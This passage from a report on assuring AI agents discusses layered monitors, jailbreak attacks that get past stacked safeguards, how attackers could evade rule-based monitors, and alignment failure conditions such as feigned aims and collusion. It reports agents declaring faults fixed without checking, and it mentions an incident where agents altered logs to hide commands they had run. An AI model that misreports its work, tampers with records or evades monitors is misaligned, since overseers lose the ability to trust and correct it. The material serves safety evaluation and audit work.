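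The extra cloud rules reduced the rule layer's misses by a fifth, but the stack as a whole caught no more actions than before. Almost all the actions the rules newly caught came from one of the study's three collections, and all four judges had already caught every one of those. A company that looked only at the rule layer's score would have wrongly concluded that the stack had improved. This result comes from one set of rules with fewer than twenty new catches, so other rule sets may well improve the stack.

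A layer whose errors are independent can still miss too much to be useful. The rule layer missed 52.9% of bad actions in a collection about cloud systems, identity and software pipelines, which the standard rules didn't cover. Even with independent errors, a layer with that miss rate lets through about half of the bad actions its partner misses.

Adding layers can also increase false refusals, since any one of them can block a harmless request. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model give harmful answers. When each safeguard was tested alone, 60 of 100 harmless prompts went unanswered under at least one of them. With all seven in place, 83 went unanswered. Some safeguards change the prompt or the instructions the model receives, and together they caused refusals that none of them caused alone, which only a test of the full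 stack could reveal.

### Hard cases or a shared blind spot

Two judges may miss the same actions because they share a blind spot, for example from similar training data, or because some actions are harder to recognise. Suppose 21% of bad actions are hard and the rest are easy. Each judge catches every easy action and misses half of the hard ones, with independent errors within each group. Each judge then misses 10.5% of all bad actions, and both miss a quarter of the hard ones, or 5.25% of the total. These are almost exactly the figures for Haiku and Opus, even though the judges in this example share no blind spot.

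Yang tried to separate the two explanations by scoring each action's difficulty by how many other layers missed it, then comparing actions of similar difficulty. When Yang measured difficulty using only the other two judges, it explained 54% of the excess joint misses. Adding the rule layer to the measure reduced this to 32%, probably because actions that are hard for text patterns are often easy for judges. Counting referrals as misses raised these figures to 62% and 48%. Because the result depends so heavily on the measure, the data can't determine how much of the excess is due to difficulty.

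The remainder may reflect difficulty that the measure failed to capture, so it is not evidence of a shared blind spot. Yang also tested whether two judges share a blind spot for encoded or disguised commands. Joint misses were less common among such commands, but there were too few cases to rule this blind spot out.

Results from other studies differ on how much difficulty matters. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiments, difficulty accounted for 71% of the association between safeguards on one model and 34% on another. In Kohli's main test, it explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy. Kohli measured difficulty by how much human annotators disagreed, and the items people disagree on may not be the ones that are hard for models.

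The distinction affects what the phone company should do about two judges that miss the same restorations. If the cases are hard because neither judge has the contract record, giving them the record should help. If the judges share a blind spot, the company needs another kind of check. A gate that compares dates would help in either case, since these cases are easy to catch that way.

### When an attacker chooses the actions

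Nobody adapted Yang's actions to get past the layers, so the results, including the effective number of 2.1 layers, describe average performance on these collections and not protection against an attacker who adapts. An attacker who knows the 174 patterns could write actions that match none of them. The rules would then catch nothing, and the joint miss rate would rise from 1.3% to Opus's own 10.5%, even if the attack did nothing to mislead Opus. The attacker could also study the seven actions that both layers missed and write more like them.

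Alotaibi and Ahmed tested safeguards against attackers that adapt. Without safeguards, their main attack succeeded on 74% of harmful requests against an older open model, Vicuna-7B. A separate model that screened prompts and answers reduced this to 3%, but a second kind of attack got past it 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search effort. A probe on the model's activations separated ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.93, but it blocked none of the prompts that the main attack had adapted to it.

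Testing safeguards separately also overstated the benefit of stacking them. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked six safeguards one at a time, leaving out the screening model, and found that 47% of harmful requests got past all six. When they attacked the assembled stack, 57% got through. The best single safeguard let through 65%, so stacking reduced the rate by 8 percentage points, less than half the 18 points that the separate tests suggested.

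Attacking each safeguard separately doesn't show how well a stack will hold up, because the attacker writes a different prompt for each one. An attacker may be able to get a request past two safeguards with two different prompts, even if no single prompt defeats both. But safeguards that rewrite the input also change what later ones receive, which can help the attacker. In this experiment, the second effect seems to have been stronger. Current models may be harder to attack than Vicuna-7B, but their developers face the same measurement problem.

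The telecom gate is less vulnerable to clever wording than Yang's rule layer because it reads a line number and a contract date instead of searching a command's text for patterns. An attacker would have to change the record or bypass the gate. Yang didn't test a deterministic check of this kind, so the figure of 2.1 isn't evidence for or against the gate.

### Shared weaknesses among alignment methods

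The same question applies to the methods developers use to make models behave well in the first place. Dung and Mai compare seven of these methods and ask which of seven conditions could make each one fail. The table shows three of the methods. In learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering changes a model's activations to strengthen or weaken concepts such as honesty.

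| Condition | Human feedback | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept extra cost or weaker performance | Safe | Unclear | Safe |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | May fail | May fail | Safe |
| Models learn early to feign good aims | May fail | Safe | May fail |
| AI systems collude | Safe | May fail | Safe |
| Narrow training causes broad misbehaviour | May fail | May fail | Safe |
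| Judging an answer is hardly easier than producing it | May fail | May fail | Safe |
| Good behaviour in training generalises in dangerous ways | May fail | May fail | May fail |

Two other methods closely resemble learning from human feedback: one replaces the human raters with an AI system, and the other trains a strong model on the judgements of a weaker supervisor. Both have all five of its weaknesses and are also open to collusion, so combining the three methods may add little protection. Debate and representation engineering share only the last weakness, so Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them. Only one of the seven methods avoids the last weakness: "Scientist AI", a proposal for systems that explain and predict without pursuing goals. Dung and Mai expect it to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future.

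They describe the analysis as exploratory, and it contains no measurements. Some ratings are also inconsistent. For iterated amplification, which trains a model on tasks that a human has broken into smaller parts, they warn of deception and collusion but mark both as safe in the table.

Two methods that share a weakness also won't necessarily fail together. Dung and Mai count a condition as a weakness if it gives a method a non-negligible chance of failing. Two methods might each fail only some of the time under the same condition, like the judges who each miss half of the hard actions, and the second would then still catch some of what the first missed. How much it would catch has to be measured, and the answer is especially uncertain for debate, because Dung and Mai knew of no highly capable general model trained with it.

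## Recording evidence and auditing agents in practice

A company that uses several of these methods gets results that cover different failures, come from different versions of its agent, and vary in strength. It needs a record of which result supports which claim. Huang kept such a record for the 456 telecom runs that include the wrongful restoration at step 28.

### Four methods on the same runs

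The runs come from τ²-Bench. The agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and GPT-4.1 simulated the customer. Both models date from early 2025, so the failure rates are a poor guide to current agents. Huang applied four checking methods in turn and counted the runs that at least one flagged.

The benchmark's outcome test failed 231 runs. It checks the final state and whether certain actions took place, but it cannot require that an action never happened. A rule checker then compared each complete trace with twenty rules from the company's policy and troubleshooting instructions. It flagged 338 runs, including 160 that had passed the outcome test, which brought the number of runs that failed at least one check to 391. The rule checker flagged all 30 forbidden restorations, 22 of which had passed the outcome test.

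The next check concerned the agent's reasons. Huang calls an action grounded if the argument for it still stands, along with everything that argument rests on, given what the agent has read so far. The argument for selling a data top-up, for example, rests on the premise that the customer's data has run out. If the agent then reads that 6 gigabytes are left, the premise falls and so does the argument for the sale. With F for "eventually", a run contains a failure of this kind if

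$F\ \exists a\ (Exec(a) \land \neg grounded(a))$

In words, the framework at some step carries out an action without standing support.

A full version of this check needs an interpreter that reads the whole conversation and tracks every argument. Huang used two simple tests instead. The agent must have seen a healthy diagnostic since its last change before it tells the customer that a fault is fixed, and it must have read that the allowance is used up before it sells a top-up. These tests flagged 117 runs, 112 for an unsupported claim of a fix and 5 for an unsupported sale. Ten of these runs had not been flagged before, which raised the total to 401. The agent declared a fault fixed 181 times, 123 of them without the required diagnostic, although some of those faults had been fixed.

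Huang trained a monitor to predict from the early steps of a run whether the run would fail the outcome test. In one run about a picture-messaging fault with six causes, the monitor raised an alarm at step 4 of 107, long before the failure was apparent.

| Method | What it reads | Runs flagged | New | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome test | Final state and required actions | 231 | 231 | 231 |
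| Rule checker | The complete trace | 338 | 160 | 391 |
| Check on reasons | What the agent had read before it acted | 117 | 10 | 401 |
| Predictive monitor | The run so far | 183 | 6 | 407 |

The last six runs deserve little weight. They all passed the outcome test, whose results the monitor was trained to predict, so by that standard they are false alarms. The monitor and the outcome test both flagged 161 runs as failing, while unrelated methods with the same flag rates would agree on about 93. This agreement isn't independent confirmation, because the monitor learned from the outcome test's labels. Its failure to detect forbidden restorations recurred in a second set of runs, with GPT-4.1 as the agent, where a monitor trained on outcomes caught none of 22.

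The rule checker flagged 407 of 456 runs (89%), but a flag does not necessarily mean that the agent did something harmful. Counting each rule at most once per run, the checker found 540 breaches, of which 502 were skipped or misplaced troubleshooting steps, such as failing to check the phone's network mode. More than half of the 540 fall under four rules that apply only to particular faults, and the agent had no access to the benchmark's record of the fault. The total of 407 also excludes a formatting rule against combining text and a tool call in one message, which the agent broke in 452 runs. Including that rule would flag nearly every run.

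Huang describes all the methods as simplified stand-ins for published ones and says the study tests the accounting rather than the accuracy of the methods. A second program, written separately from the same rule texts, gave the same verdict in all 9,120 combinations of rule and run. That makes a programming error unlikely, but both programs would share any misreading of the policy. A language model, not a person, reviewed the two tests of the agent's reasons.

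### The assurance ledger

Huang's assurance ledger has an entry for each obligation. An obligation consists of a system version, a formula, a condition for when the formula applies, and the type of claim required (exact, a count on a test suite, or a bound on risk). Each piece of evidence has its own record, which lists the system version it came from, what the method could observe, the type of claim it supports, the result, the assumptions, and the origin of the data.

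An obligation is "established" only if the evidence concerns the same version and the same tests or population, its assumptions have support, and it is at least as strong as the required claim. An obligation is "addressed" if the company has a method that could decide it but the evidence is missing or insufficient. It is "unaddressed" if no available method could decide it. The ledger also separates checks that nobody has run from checks that ran and found nothing, because many dashboards show the two the same way.

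| Obligation | System version | Claim required | Evidence | Status and gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No top-up above 2 gigabytes | Without gate | No breach in the 456 runs | Applied in 181 runs, never broken | Established for these runs |
| No restoration after a record shows an ended contract | Without gate | No breach in the 456 runs | Applied in 32 runs, broken in 30 | Not established: breaches found |
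| The same rule | With gate | Exact | The gate's logic | Established if every call passes through the gate and it keeps the history |
| The other 19 rules | With gate | No breach in a test suite | None | Addressed, but nobody has run the gated agent |
| No restoration after a contract has actually ended | Both | Exact | None | Unaddressed: no source shows the true state |
| Chance of breaking any rule below a set limit | Both | Risk bound | None | Unaddressed: no suitable method |

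Seven of the twenty rules are established on the test runs. To count as established, a rule needed to apply only once and never be broken. If the company required at least 100 runs in which a rule applied, only five of the seven would qualify.

Huang proves that, for a fixed list of obligations, adding a method never increases the number that are unaddressed. But a company could make the ledger show fewer gaps by leaving awkward requirements off the list. Huang therefore includes an entry for all rules missing from the list and marks it as unaddressed. This entry acknowledges the omissions but doesn't tell an auditor which rules are missing, so the auditor still has to compare the list with the policy.

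### One rule on two system versions

The gate added no runs to the total of 407, because the rule checker had already flagged every restoration the gate would have refused. But the gate allows an exact guarantee under the assumptions in the table, rather than only a count of breaches.

This exact claim is about the gate. The model behind it still proposes the same forbidden calls, so the claim no longer applies if somebody removes the gate or connects the model to a second system without one. The company also can't add the exact claim to the seven counts and say that its agent complies with eight rules, because the seven counts come from the agent without the gate and the exact claim comes from the agent with it.

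Evidence doesn't transfer automatically in the other direction either, because the recordings are useful only up to the first refused call. After a refusal at step 28, the agent might have transferred the customer at once or broken a different rule while looking for another way to help.

The company could still use much of the earlier evidence, because a gate that does nothing until it refuses a call leaves a run unchanged up to that point. The 426 runs without a forbidden restoration could have happened the same way with the gate in place, so the company would have to continue only the other 30 from the refused call. This reasoning fails if anything else changes along with the gate, for instance if engineers mention the gate in the agent's prompt.

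### The runs that nothing flagged

The four methods together leave 49 runs unflagged. Each method detects only its own kind of failure, and some of the company's requirements fall outside all four. For example, the policy bars the agent from giving subjective recommendations, but none of the twenty rules covers this. An agent that persuaded a customer to choose a more expensive plan could have followed every rule, supported every claim and passed the outcome test.

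Somebody could read all 49 runs, which is far less work than reading 456. Any new kind of failure they found could become a rule that a program checks across the whole collection, including runs already flagged for other reasons. If they found nothing, the company would have one reader's judgement about the 49 runs, which is worth recording as a separate piece of evidence with its own assumptions.

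### From a ledger to an assurance case

A ledger shows only what each result supports. An assurance case is meant to explain why those results together justify deploying the agent. In the structure Lee and colleagues use, an argument connects each claim to narrower claims or directly to evidence.

Suppose the phone company claims that its gated agent will not restore lines whose contracts have ended. The argument might divide this into four narrower claims:

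| Narrower claim | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|
| The gate refuses whenever a record shows an ended contract | A proof about the gate's code |
| Every call that can restore a line goes through the gate | A review of the agent's tools and database permissions |
| The records are current | A sample of contracts checked against the shops' own papers |
| The rule matches what the company wants | Approval by whoever is responsible for the policy |

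The claim depends on all four. A proof of the first does not make up for a missing review of the second, and in many companies the third would have no evidence at all. Laying out the argument this way makes such gaps easy to find.

Outside readers can then dispute the argument as well as the data. One example is *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic had argued in February 2026 that there was very low catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR, which had access to some non-public material, concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. This finding does not rule out that the risk is low.

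### Certificates and continuing evidence

In aviation or rail, engineers can usually finish an assurance case and leave it alone until the design changes. Lee and colleagues explain that this works badly for AI because companies often rent their models, and the provider may update a model without notice. The system that passed the tests may not be the one in use a month later.

An approval can be tied to an exact version of an agent. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes a signed certificate that contains the agent's permitted range of operation, the test scenarios, the results, a verdict and the date. An agent that passes at least 95% of the scenarios is approved. Between 80% and 95%, a senior person has to decide, and below 80% deployment is blocked. The signature covers the agent's code, the model version and the version of the ontology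 (a formal description of the industry's concepts and regulations, from which the scenarios come). Changing any of the three invalidates the certificate. It also expires after a set time and can't be transferred to another agent.

Before launch, Tuan and Sanyal tested an agent that screened new customers at a Vietnamese bank, without letting its decisions take effect. They found that it missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a misconfigured rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names.

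A single pass rate is a weak basis for approving an agent. The telecom agent complied with the contract rule in 426 of 456 runs, or 93.4%, just below the approval threshold. But the rule applied in only 32 of those runs, and the agent broke it in 30 of them. With slightly fewer expired contracts among the test cases, the same agent would have been approved.

The certificate is also still largely a design. It requires scenarios that cover at least 95% of the applicable regulations, but the pilot's scenarios covered 48.3%. The pilot did not test the certificate's expiry or its link to a version. That link is hard to guarantee for a rented model, because the phone company can sign the version name the provider reports but can't fingerprint the model itself.

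The other response is to keep collecting evidence while the agent works. Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* describes an assurance case that a program rebuilds whenever a component changes. Each claim is a small machine-readable record with a property, a measured value, the method of measurement, the conditions, and a cryptographic fingerprint of the component it describes. If engineers replace the component, the fingerprint no longer matches, so the program can identify which claims need new evidence. Claims can also depend on each other. For instance, a system counts as "truthful" only if separate records establish that its data are accurate and that it retrieves the right documents.

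Such automation is reliable only if its rules for combining claims are sound. In one of Zhao's examples, two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote on an answer, and the program gives the pair the lower score, 0.6, as a conservative choice. But if the pair is right only when both models are, and their errors fall on different inputs, the true figure could be as low as 0.4.

| | Certificate before deployment | Continuing evidence |
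|---|---|---|
| What it rests on | Tests of one version in chosen scenarios | Logs, monitor results and incidents from real use |
| When it is available | Before the first customer | Only after customers have been exposed |
| What invalidates it | A change to the code, model or rules, or expiry | Missing or altered logs, a broken monitor, or results pooled across versions |
| What can go unnoticed | New kinds of customer or attack, which leave the signed version unchanged | Breaches that the log does not record |

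Frequent updates weaken continuing evidence. If 2,000 independent conversations contain no breach, the company can be 95% confident that the breach rate is below about 0.15%. If it changed the model ten times during that period, there are only about 200 conversations for each version, and the bound for the current one is about 1.5%. To pool all 2,000, the company would have to argue that the changes did not affect compliance with the rule.

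Medical regulation offers a compromise between starting again after every change and ignoring changes. The US Food and Drug Administration has final guidance on "predetermined change control plans", in which a manufacturer states in advance which changes it intends to make and how it will test them. The phone company could likewise decide in advance that a new greeting requires fifty test conversations and a new model requires the full set.

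Researchers have paid little attention to how long evidence about agents stays valid. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) sorted 262 papers on validating agents by their main concern and found 105 on behaviour but only 14 on validity over time. One person selected the papers and the study didn't assess their quality, so the counts measure how much attention each concern has received, not how much is known about it.

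### Coding agents that finish without checking

The telecom agent often declared a fault fixed without checking. Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, found something similar in ordinary office work. They examined all 45 available sessions that one of them had held with the Copilot coding agent between April and October 2026. They divided the sessions into episodes, each running from one human message to the next. The agent changed code in 893 episodes. They counted an episode as unverified if the agent ran no check after its last code change.

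A program classified the episodes, and its first version gave a figure of 42.1%. When the first author examined a random sample of 30 episodes it had labelled unverified, 10 turned out to contain a check. The agent had tested its work in ways the program didn't recognise, for example by running a short script. After three revisions the figure was 25.1%. In new samples, 25 of 30 episodes labelled unverified really were, and so was 1 of 30 labelled verified. Correcting for both kinds of error gives

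$0.251 \times \frac{25}{30} + 0.749 \times \frac{1}{30} \approx 0.234$

or about one episode in four, with a 95% interval from 17.1% to 35.7%. The agent also kept to-do lists. Of 322 items that it marked as completed after editing files, 186 had no check between the edit and the mark.

These figures come from one developer and one product, and the developer who did the work also judged the samples. They could be too high, because the program can't detect tests that the developer ran outside the agent. They could also be too low, because the program records only that a check took place, so a failed test counts as verification. Only 4.5% of the checks were formal tests. The agent usually ran the changed program or looked at the result in a browser.

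Khan and K S also built a prototype log for such work. It separates what an agent requested from what took effect, a distinction that mattered for 40 of 3,548 edits, which the agent requested but which never succeeded. A log that recorded requests alone would show all 40 as real. To reveal later tampering, each entry includes a fingerprint computed from the new event and the fingerprint before it:

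$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$

Here $e_i$ is the event, $h_i$ is its fingerprint, H is the function that computes it, and the two bars mean that one text follows the other. Altering an old event changes its fingerprint, so no later fingerprint matches. Checking the whole log of 42,398 events took about a third of a second, so computing time is no reason to do without such a log.

Somebody who controls the whole log can alter an event and recompute every fingerprint after it, so the company should regularly store the latest fingerprint where that person can't reach it. The chain also protects an event only once it is in the log, so it would not have helped in OpenAI's July incident, where agents made the record show a different command from the one they had run.

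Detailed logs can expose secrets. In 16 of the 45 sessions, the raw records contained text that looked like passwords or access keys, often because the agent had repeated them in its messages. The prototype filters events before it stores them and keeps no message or file content. This protects the developer, but it also prevents an auditor from using the log to judge whether a message to a customer was misleading.

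### Assessors inside AI companies

A phone company can inspect its own gate and logs, but to learn how its supplier trained the model, it depends on the supplier or on outsiders whom the supplier admits. Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this isn't enough, because a model can do harm inside the supplier long before release, much of the risk depends on the supplier's monitoring and procedures, and models may recognise that they are being tested. Apollo Research adds that tests of a finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development.

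In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic has no veto over what they publish. However, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

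This power over details proved important within weeks. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the removal and to state whether its findings depended on the removed evidence. Readers therefore know METR's conclusion and know that they can't check most of the reasons for it. Earlier reviews had a similar restriction. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and then approved which non-public information it could disclose.

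OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their terms are narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes four months of work on whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

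| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | OpenAI approves the staff, who stay for six weeks |
| Access | Similar to an employee's, including internal tools | Limited by agreed rules, but covering training, evaluations and internal use | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents |
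| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic can require redactions | Public reports, with the right to explain the limits of the work | Transluce controls the text, but OpenAI can request redactions and no results on internal-only models may appear |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the pilot falls short of the promise, which he dates to 12 September.

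The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is probably the most serious restriction, because Apollo Research says outsiders tend to miss the risks of those models. Transluce will examine at least one of them. Its complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody outside the company's management will see them, but the public won't. On the other hand, Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, and it will report which requests for access the company refused.

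Even unrestricted assessments of this kind would cover only part of what the phone company needs, because they concern the model and its developer's procedures. No assessor at Anthropic or OpenAI examines the company's own deployment, including its prompt, tools, gate and customer records.

### What the law requires

The agreements with assessors are voluntary, but some legal requirements will take effect in the next few years. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to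 The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

The duties to publish a framework, report incidents and submit to audits all produce evidence, but none requires a developer to prove anything formally or to run a monitor on its agents. They are also aimed at the companies that develop the most advanced models, not at a phone company that rents one.

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring the layers of evidence, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. According to Khan and K S, Article 12 requires such a system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, and Article 14 requires effective human oversight, including the ability to understand an output and decide not to use it. Tuan and Sanyal add that high-risk systems need a conformity assessment. They designed their certificate with Article 9 (risk management) and Article 15 (accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity)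 in mind.

Article 12 requires developers to record the trace that a monitor needs, but it does not require them to check that trace against temporal rules. None of the four articles requires a formal proof. A developer could use a proof or a monitor to help show compliance with the articles, or rely on tests and human review. The telecom agent would probably not count as high-risk anyway, since its work is ordinary customer service.

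Rules for particular industries can go further. Mirto and colleagues note that the European Union's Medical Devices Regulation requires manufacturers to monitor products after they go on sale, so makers of medical AI have a legal duty to keep collecting evidence. In Vietnam, a law in effect since March 2026 classifies AI in banking and insurance as high-risk, and Tuan and Sanyal report that companies have until September 2027 to comply.
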